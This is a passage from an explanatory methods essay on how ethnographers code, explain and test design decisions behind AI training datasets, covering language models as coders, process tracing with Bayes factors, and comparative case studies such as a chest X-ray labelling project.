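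High agreement doesn't show that the codes are good, since two coders can make the same mistake. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) therefore adds an independent expert for cases where human coders and a language model disagree. The expert compares their codes without knowing which came from the model.

### What language models can code

The best measured results are for tasks in which people have already written the labels. Ernst and Treude collected the evidence for software engineering:

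| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A model applied an existing codebook to user stories, which are short statements of what a user needs | Kappa above 0.7 with human analysts; poor results when the prompt contained no examples |
| Six models did ten annotation tasks on five datasets | As much agreement as between people on simple tasks; much less where the answer depended on context, such as inferring causes |
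| Judges compared human and AI codes for the same interviews without knowing the source | A preference for the AI codes of 61%, but AI themes that paid less attention to implied meanings |

The first result is better than the kappa of 0.61 in the invented example, so a model can already be a reasonable second coder for sorting thousands of short texts. The third result is more surprising, because the judges tended to prefer the model's codes even though the human researchers had used an interpretive method. Judges who haven't spent weeks with the interviews may find a neat, well-worded code easier to like. The result still matters, because researchers choose between codes on similar impressions.

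These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and a newer one may well handle context better. It could also read all the hospital's notes at once instead of a single passage. But Holt's "Fine" looks like consent on paper, and if the ethnographer didn't write down the tone or the look that went with it, neither a model nor a human colleague can recover them. Ernst and Treude also worry that models will miss the negative case, the one incident that should make a researcher abandon an explanation. Finding 40 passages about deadlines is helpful, but the ethnographer needs the one in which a team had plenty of time and dropped the label anyway.

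Few researchers report using AI for qualitative coding. Ernst and Treude looked through the 2025 proceedings of three conferences and found 250 papers that used qualitative coding. Seven reported using generative AI for it, but none used it to develop themes from the data. Three used it to apply existing labels or do something similar, three studied how researchers might use such tools, and one used a model to choose videos. The real number is probably higher, because popular coding programs such as ATLAS.ti and MAXQDA now include AI features, as does Google Sheets. A researcher who writes "we coded in ATLAS.ti" may have coded with or without AI.

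Even people who review the field differ in whether they use AI. Ernst and Treude had ChatGPT search the papers for AI use and supply a quotation for each case it found, and one of the two researchers then checked the quotations. Deng and colleagues read all 161 studies in their review without generative AI.

Transcription is the least controversial use of AI, though it may save less work than expected. Graetsch and colleagues used an automatic transcription service but still spent two hours correcting and anonymising the text for every hour of meeting. Technical terms, multiple speakers and varied accents caused errors. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because an ethnographer who has signed a nondisclosure agreement with an AI company may not be free to paste field notes into another company's chatbot.

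### Measuring meaning or interpreting it

Carrie Friese, a former doctoral student of Clarke's who co-wrote the second edition of *Situational Analysis*, raises an objection that better models would not remove. In *Interpretivism and AI*, Friese (2026) argues that measuring meaning and interpreting it are different activities, and that researchers have begun to measure meaning and call it interpretation.

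The main example is computational grounded theory, a method by the sociologist Laura Nelson in which people interpret patterns that algorithms find in large collections of text. Nelson writes that it can "measure meaning", and that measuring meaning has always been central to inductive grounded theory. Friese, who trained in grounded theory, doesn't recognise the method in this description. Nelson's article refers to content analysis, a separate method based on counting, where Friese expected grounded theory's own coding. It also classes Charmaz as an inductive grounded theorist, although Friese thinks Charmaz had no interest in measuring meaning.

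Friese complains that people who look for general laws through measurement call their work interpretive because researchers treat "positivist" as an insult, so readers can no longer tell what kind of claim they are getting. Friese does not object to counting itself. Some of Friese's students at the London School of Economics want to study social media, which is hard to do well without counting, and Friese has used counts to decide which academic texts to read closely.

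The invented hospital illustrates the difference. A program could go through the notes of 50 meetings and count how often someone mentions a deadline shortly before the team drops a label. This measurement would be a useful check on the idea that deadlines matter, but it would not show what the silence after Marcus said "Friday" meant to the people in the room. To learn that, the ethnographer has to ask them, compare their answers and decide whom to believe.

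But the distinction doesn't settle what a language model is doing when it suggests a code. Labelling Holt's "Fine" as "giving way reluctantly" would look much more like interpreting than counting, and the ethnographer could check the label by talking to Holt. ATLAS.ti now suggests codes, and Friese asks whether its makers designed the suggestions to measure meaning or to interpret it. Clarke told Friese that the program's early developers had consulted Strauss, and it still has tools for line-by-line coding, diagrams and memos. Friese knows about the suggestion feature from promotional videos and doesn't test it, so the question remains open.

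Friese prefers Marres's approach to the videos of self-driving cars, which was to use the digital system and then ask how it had affected the analysis. An ethnographer could do this with AI coding by saving every suggestion, including rejected ones. It would be wise to code a few meetings by hand first, because it is hard to think of a code like "taking doubt out of the schema" when the screen already shows "time pressure".

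## Do these studies explain design decisions or only describe them?

Even with good codes and a full map, a researcher may not know why a team chose as it did. A researcher who writes that something "shaped" a dataset could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence. The table applies the four claims to the invented hospital team, which dropped the label "cannot tell" three days before training.

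| Claim | Example (invented) | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| What the team decided | It removed "cannot tell" from the guidelines | Dated versions of the guidelines |
| How the decision came about | The doctors disagreed, Lena suggested a rule, Marcus mentioned Friday, and Lena deleted the label | Field notes that keep the order of events, checked against emails |
| Why this option and not another | With another month, the team would have written a rule | A similar team with more time, or evidence that fits only one explanation |
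| What the decision did to the trained model | The model moves some patients down the radiologist's list | Models trained with and without the label |

Coding and mapping can support the claims about what happened and how, but they mostly provide possible explanations of why it happened. A researcher who enters Friday's deadline under "conditions" in axial coding has proposed a cause but not tested it. A line on a situational map is even weaker evidence of a cause. A line joining the rented computing time to the deleted label looks the same whether the rental forced the decision, gave Marcus an excuse or merely came up in the same meeting. Neither method can show what happened to the model, which nobody had trained yet.

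Lichterman and Reed (2014), in *Theory and Contrastive Explanation in Ethnography*, set out a way to move from describing how something happened to explaining why. The researcher asks why one thing happened instead of a specific alternative, then looks for cases where the alternative did happen. Their main example is Lichterman's study of eight church-sponsored volunteer groups in one metropolitan area. A coalition called Park Cluster gave the people it served a say in several of its projects. Other projects, including some of Park Cluster's own, gave the people they served no say. Lichterman argued that the way volunteers worked together inside a group affected the relationships they could sustain outside it. Church sponsorship and location couldn't explain the difference, because all the groups shared them.

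### Did regulation shape the schema?

Zając and colleagues name regulation as one of five factors that shaped the ground truth schemas of three health-technology organisations. They suggest that the law limits which data a team may collect, which in turn limits which labels make sense. In the version reprinted in Zając's thesis, they write in the discussion that outside constraints "can affect" the design of the schema, but in the conclusion they use the stronger word "condition".

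There is decent evidence that regulation limited the data teams could use. A data scientist at the large technology company said that people wanted to check products for bias but privacy rules prevented them from using some of the data. A product owner there said that a new study with a slightly different scope could need a new contract with the hospital. A data scientist at the start-up listed 21 sets of rules to consider.

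The link from the data to the labels is harder to establish. The researchers observed schema design only in the chest X-ray project, yet their section on regulation quotes nobody from that project. They attribute the missing links between a patient's successive images to privacy concerns and report that the gap caused difficulties in designing the schema, but they don't identify a label that the team changed or dropped as a result. They do connect cost to the labels, through the cap on labelled images.

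If the law explains the missing links, someone must have wanted them, or at least considered them, before learning that they weren't allowed. According to the paper, the project negotiated for the data that its data scientists believed necessary and sufficient, given their resources and the law. The law may therefore have prevented the team from getting the links, the team may have lacked the resources to get them, or the data scientists may have thought they didn't need them. The project dates from 2020 and the observations began in May 2021, so the researchers may not have seen the negotiation.

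Comparing the three organisations shows little about how regulation affected their design decisions. All of them worked in Europe and had to comply with its data protection law, so the law may have affected each one but can't easily explain the differences between them. The researchers make good use of the differences in finances and customers. The X-ray project rationed its radiologists' time, whereas the large company's priorities depended heavily on what customers asked for. To isolate the effect of regulation, researchers would need to study a team with a similar budget under a different privacy law, or one team before and after a rule changed.

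So the published evidence better supports the claim that regulation limited the data than the claim that it shaped the schema. The regulatory and cost explanations conflict less when we ask Lichterman and Reed's kind of question. Regulation is a plausible reason that radiologists had to judge each image without the earlier ones, but the budget is a more plausible one for the project's inability to match a competitor's 127 findings. Zając and colleagues could accept both explanations, since they say that they separated the factors for analysis and that the factors affect one another.

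### Tracing the process within one case

If no suitable comparison team exists, or none will let an ethnographer in, researchers can use process tracing to test causal claims within a single case. *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) defines it as using observations to judge whether and how a cause is connected to one outcome. The researcher works out what they would expect to find if each explanation were true, then looks for it.

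Some evidence works as a "hoop test", where failing rules out an explanation but passing doesn't prove it. If the X-ray team learned of the privacy rule only after it had ordered the data, the rule can't have caused the order. A "smoking gun" is evidence that seems to fit only one explanation, such as a letter in which a lawyer strikes the links from a request that was otherwise agreed and funded. The table lists evidence a researcher could look for in the X-ray project.

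| Evidence to look for | If regulation decided it | If cost decided it | If nobody saw a need |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of the data request | Asks for the links | Asks for the links | Doesn't mention them |
| Letters from lawyers | Refuse the links | Allow them or don't mention them | Don't mention them |
| Price for linking the images | Affordable, or nobody asked | Too high | Nobody asked |
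| A later project with more money but the same law | Still has no links | Has the links | Has them if a doctor asked in time |

The first draft could rule out the idea that nobody saw a need, but it couldn't separate regulation from cost. The lawyers' letters could.

Most evidence is less decisive than a smoking gun, and a little arithmetic helps in weighing it. Suppose the invented hospital's dataset also lacks links between a patient's X-rays. The ethnographer finds an email of 3 February in which the hospital's lawyer tells Lena to leave them out. Lena ordered the data on 10 February. The ethnographer judges that there was a 60% chance of finding such an email if regulation drove the decision, and a 10% chance if cost did. The email is therefore six times likelier under regulation, a ratio called the **Bayes factor**. The rule for updating is:

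odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

If regulation and cost seemed equally likely before, the odds are now 6 to 1 in favour of regulation, a probability of about 86%. A colleague who first thought cost three times as likely would now favour regulation by 2 to 1. Suppose the ethnographer then finds a discouraging price for the linking work, dated 1 February, and judges this evidence three times as likely if cost drove the decision as if regulation did. The ethnographer's odds for regulation fall to 2 to 1, and the colleague favours cost again, by 3 to 2.

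The email's value as evidence depends heavily on its date. An email sent on 20 February, ten days after the order, might be a justification for a choice the team had already made. If such an email were equally likely under both explanations, it wouldn't change the odds. The calculation also treats regulation and cost as rival explanations. If the ethnographer suspects that the decision needed both, that is a third explanation with its own predictions.

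The obvious weakness is that the ethnographer made up the six. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, show how much the choice of numbers can affect the result. In their example, a researcher has twelve pieces of evidence about why a country's democracy collapsed. Nine, including a secret memo, point to the elites and three to weak institutions. The researcher treats the memo as 50 times likelier if the elites were responsible, and gives every other piece a ratio of 5 to 1 in the direction it points. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 156,250 to 1 for the elites over weak institutions. A colleague who agrees about which way every piece points, but uses 2 for the memo and 1.5 for the rest, gets about 15 to 1.

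López and colleagues propose counting the evidence instead. They imagine a pool of all the evidence the researcher could have found. If the elites were responsible, more than half of the pool should point to them, and if institutions were, at most half should. The chance that nine of twelve pieces of evidence point to the elites is 14.7% under the first explanation, averaged over every share above one half, and 0.71% under the second, averaged over every share up to one half. This gives a Bayes factor of about 20.7. The institutional explanation fits the evidence best if the pool is split evenly, in which case the chance is 220/4,096, or 5.4%, and the Bayes factor falls to 2.7. López and colleagues would set that explanation aside only if the first factor is at least 20 and the second is above 1, so this example just passes.

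The result passes only if the search was fair. If the researcher had been 1% more likely to find any given piece of evidence about the elites than one about institutions, the result would fall to the threshold. This is worrying for ethnographers, because a gatekeeper often decides whom they meet.

Counting can also mislead in a study of design decisions. People in a company may complain about money every week and mention the law only once, in the letter that ends the discussion. A count would then rank cost above the law, even though the law decided the matter. López and colleagues let a researcher count an important document several times, which deals with the problem but brings back some of the judgement they wanted to avoid. The method seems most useful as a check on overconfidence. An ethnographer studying one decision would still do better to look for the document that settled it.

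### Where new explanations come from

Process tracing can only compare explanations that someone has already thought of. Grounded theorists are supposed to come up with new explanations, but Timmermans and Tavory (2012), in *Theory Construction in Qualitative Research*, think they have produced few. They blame the method's reliance on induction, which generalises from observed cases. A researcher who watches ten teams drop a label before a deadline may conclude that teams tend to do this. But the researcher already had the ideas of a label and a deadline, and watching an eleventh team do the same won't add a new idea.

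They recommend starting from abduction, the kind of reasoning that Engdahl used. The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce set it out in three steps:

1. Somebody observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be expected.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

In the invented meeting, Amin rejected a written rule before Marcus had mentioned Friday. This is surprising if the deadline explains why the team dropped the label. Perhaps the rule about old scarring, which the team wrote in March, had failed, and Amin and Holt still disagreed about scarring as often as before. That would explain Amin's impatience. The ethnographer can check by comparing their labels for scarred lungs before and after March. A sharp fall in disagreements would count against this new explanation.

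The reasoning gives the ethnographer only a suspicion, and the remark that prompted it can't also be an independent test of that suspicion. An ethnographer who thought that senior doctors always get their way might see the remark as one more example rather than a surprise. Timmermans and Tavory therefore want researchers to know many theories without committing to any, as "informed theoretical agnostics". This contradicts Glaser's advice to put off reading the literature.

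In *Abduction*, Reichertz counters that at least Strauss and Corbin's version of grounded theory contains abduction, along with a form of induction. Charmaz also made room for abduction, though after an inductive start. The practical difference may be small for a researcher who already writes memos about puzzling incidents. It is larger for one who codes everything, groups the codes and reports the biggest groups, since that researcher is unlikely to report an incident that happened only once.

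### When developers learn from experts and when they don't

In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran asked when AI developers at a large New York fashion company, which they call Weave, manage to learn what they need from experts in other departments, and when they don't. One of them followed the company's AI team from October 2019 to December 2023, attending weekly project meetings, reading Slack channels and interviewing some experts without the developers present. They coded the material, reconstructed a timeline for each project and compared two projects with opposite outcomes.

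| | Distributing stock | Scheduling shop staff |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May 2020 to May 2022 | July 2021 to December 2023 |
| Who controlled the task | "Allocators", who sent products to about 180 stores | Store managers, district managers and the retail finance team all had a say |
| Importance to the experts | The main part of an allocator's job | A side task for store managers, who cared more about sales |
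| How experts did it | In broadly the same way | Differently from store to store |
| Problem the developers chose | Forecasting sales more accurately | Meeting targets for payroll as a share of sales |
| Outcome | Allocators adopted the tool | The company scrapped the tool |

Narayanan and colleagues conclude that developers learn more from experts when one group clearly controls a task, the task is central to that group's work and its members do it in similar ways. The choice of projects rules out several other explanations. The same developers worked on both projects, knew equally little about the task at the start of each, and interviewed and shadowed experts in the same way. The successful project came first, so inexperience can't explain the other's failure.

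Fear of losing one's job doesn't explain it either. Earlier research suggested that experts hold back knowledge when a new technology threatens their core work. At Weave, the allocators cooperated even though the tool dealt with their core task, while the store managers, for whom scheduling was a side task, were more reluctant. The allocators would have had reason to be afraid, since by December 2023 the company employed about half as many of them.

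The comparison can't show which of the three conditions mattered, because all three were present in one project and absent in the other. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and the study covers two. The projects also differed in their existing tools. The allocators already had a forecasting tool with an obvious weakness, and the developers could replace it without changing the screen. The store managers had no comparable tool. Reading chest X-rays would be a useful third case, because radiologists don't all do it in the same way, even though it is central to their work and largely under their control.

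The three conditions also do not explain why the developers settled on payroll targets, only why they had no agreed problem to work on. District managers wanted a forecast of how many people would visit each store. Store managers wanted more hours for their best staff. The developers doubted the finance team's plan, because sales depended on how many people were working and not the other way round. One compared the project to surfing and complained that "we don't know which wave to ride". In the end the developers followed the finance team because it persisted. It had been the most involved, and pleasing it seemed the easiest way to finish.

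### Can anyone check the explanation or use it elsewhere?

*Subjective causality and counterfactuals in the social sciences toward an ethnographic causality?* defends causal claims based on only a few cases, such as two projects or three organisations, when comparable cases are scarce. The article argues that ethnographers can draw on people's own beliefs about what caused an event and what would otherwise have happened. Small, in *Causal Thinking and Ethnographic Research*, likewise treats the counterfactual model common in quantitative work as only one of several ways to think about cause. These arguments are fair within limits, since a researcher with few sites can show that regulation limited a particular dataset but not how often regulation has that effect.

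However, people's own explanations can be unreliable, because memories fade and people like to have had good reasons. "The law made us do it" is an attractive explanation in an interview because it blames nobody in the room. Suppose Lena would say this 90% of the time if it were true, and 60% of the time if the team had really been saving money. Her statement would then have a Bayes factor of only 1.5, compared with 6 for the lawyer's email. The interview is still worth doing, since it may be how the ethnographer learns that the email exists.

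Lichterman and Reed accept that different theories can lead to different plausible causal arguments, and that the findings alone aren't always enough to choose between them. Narayanan and colleagues read research on expertise and on how occupations work together, and their final categories all concerned how the company organised its tasks and departments. A specialist in office politics might have started with the finance team. But a theory mainly determines which question the researcher asks. Once the question is fixed, evidence can still rule out some answers. For example, the allocators' cooperation counts against the explanation that they feared being replaced. It is harder to choose between two theories that answer the same question and predict the same evidence.

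Researchers can't repeat a design meeting to see whether the team makes the same decision again, but others can re-examine the evidence. López and colleagues tried a version of this with six published papers. They had two AI agents code the observations in each paper, one interpreting them in favour of the author's argument and the other resisting it. An observation counted only if the agents agreed, and the researchers then checked the coding by hand. This is a stricter test than ordinary agreement between coders because the agents start from opposing positions, but it still depends on what the original author chose to publish. Ethnographers bound by confidentiality often can't share their notes, but they could publish a dated list of documents and say what each explanation had led them to expect.

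A finding can also be useful elsewhere without being typical. Zając and colleagues studied only radiology and clinical trials in the Global North, so their five factors shouldn't be used to forecast what will happen in a team labelling hate speech in Nairobi. A more specific statement is easier to apply elsewhere: *if a team can't tell which images belong to the same patient, its annotators can't label changes over time.* Someone studying another team can check whether the condition holds there. Narayanan and colleagues generalise much further, from AI developers to sustainability officers and legal aid lawyers who also need other people's expertise. For those groups, the model is still an untested hypothesis.

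### What the decision does to the model

Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025), in *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained*, come close to claiming an effect on the finished system. They studied a Canadian hospital that was developing AI to schedule operations. They attended 23 meetings, shadowed scheduling clerks for 82 hours, held 56 interviews and read 478 pages of design documents. They argue that early choices about what to represent narrowed what the system could support.

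The effect of one choice follows from the design itself, so no experiment is needed to establish it. The system gave priority to patients whose operations the hospital had already cancelled, but it recorded only cancellations made on the day of surgery. It therefore couldn't give priority to someone whose operation the hospital had cancelled the night before, however far that person had travelled.

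The predictions are different. The system was to learn from past records how long operations take, but some specialties left preparation time out of these records and others left out anaesthesia. According to a clerk, one surgeon always put down two and a half hours for operations that took at least three and a half. Such records could well distort the predictions, but nobody can tell from meetings and documents by how much. To find out, someone would have to train a second model on corrected records and compare the two. Bhardwaj and Faraj compare the design with the clerks' everyday practice, not with a system built differently.

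The Mars terrain classifier in *Position* comes closer to the necessary test. Both models learned from the same pixels, so different images can't explain why accuracy rose from 74% to 92% when the team merged 14 types of terrain into five. But the scoring changed along with the labels. If the old model confused two types of sand that the team later merged, its answer would now count as correct. If 18 of its 26 mistakes per 100 pixels were of this sort, it would have scored 92% on the five types without retraining. A fairer comparison would convert the old model's answers to the five types, then look for pixels on which the two models still differ.

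*Position* also cites tests of other decisions made before training. Undocumented processing had made some public MRI data artificially easy to work with, and a model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans. For ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, researchers found that changing how they sampled the images could greatly alter accuracy, even when the source and other steps stayed the same. These tests show that such decisions can have large effects, but not why anyone made them. No published study seems to follow a team's argument about a schema and then retrain the model with the option the team rejected.

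Weave tested its scheduling tool by giving it to 20 stores and comparing them with a control group. Revenue and costs didn't change, apparently because store managers ignored the tool. The test showed that the tool failed in the stores, but not whether a forecast of visitor numbers would have done better.

In the invented hospital, a fair test would need more than two models, because training usually involves some randomness and even models trained on identical labels will differ a little. Lena could train five models with "cannot tell" and five without it, then compare the 100 patients each one puts at the top of the radiologist's list. Suppose two models trained on the same labels share 92 of those patients on average, and two trained on different labels share 78. The difference of 14 patients roughly measures what Tuesday's decision changed. With 4,000 training images, ten runs would probably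 be affordable. A company training a large language model couldn't repeat the whole process ten times, so it would have to try the alternatives on smaller models and hope the effect carried over.
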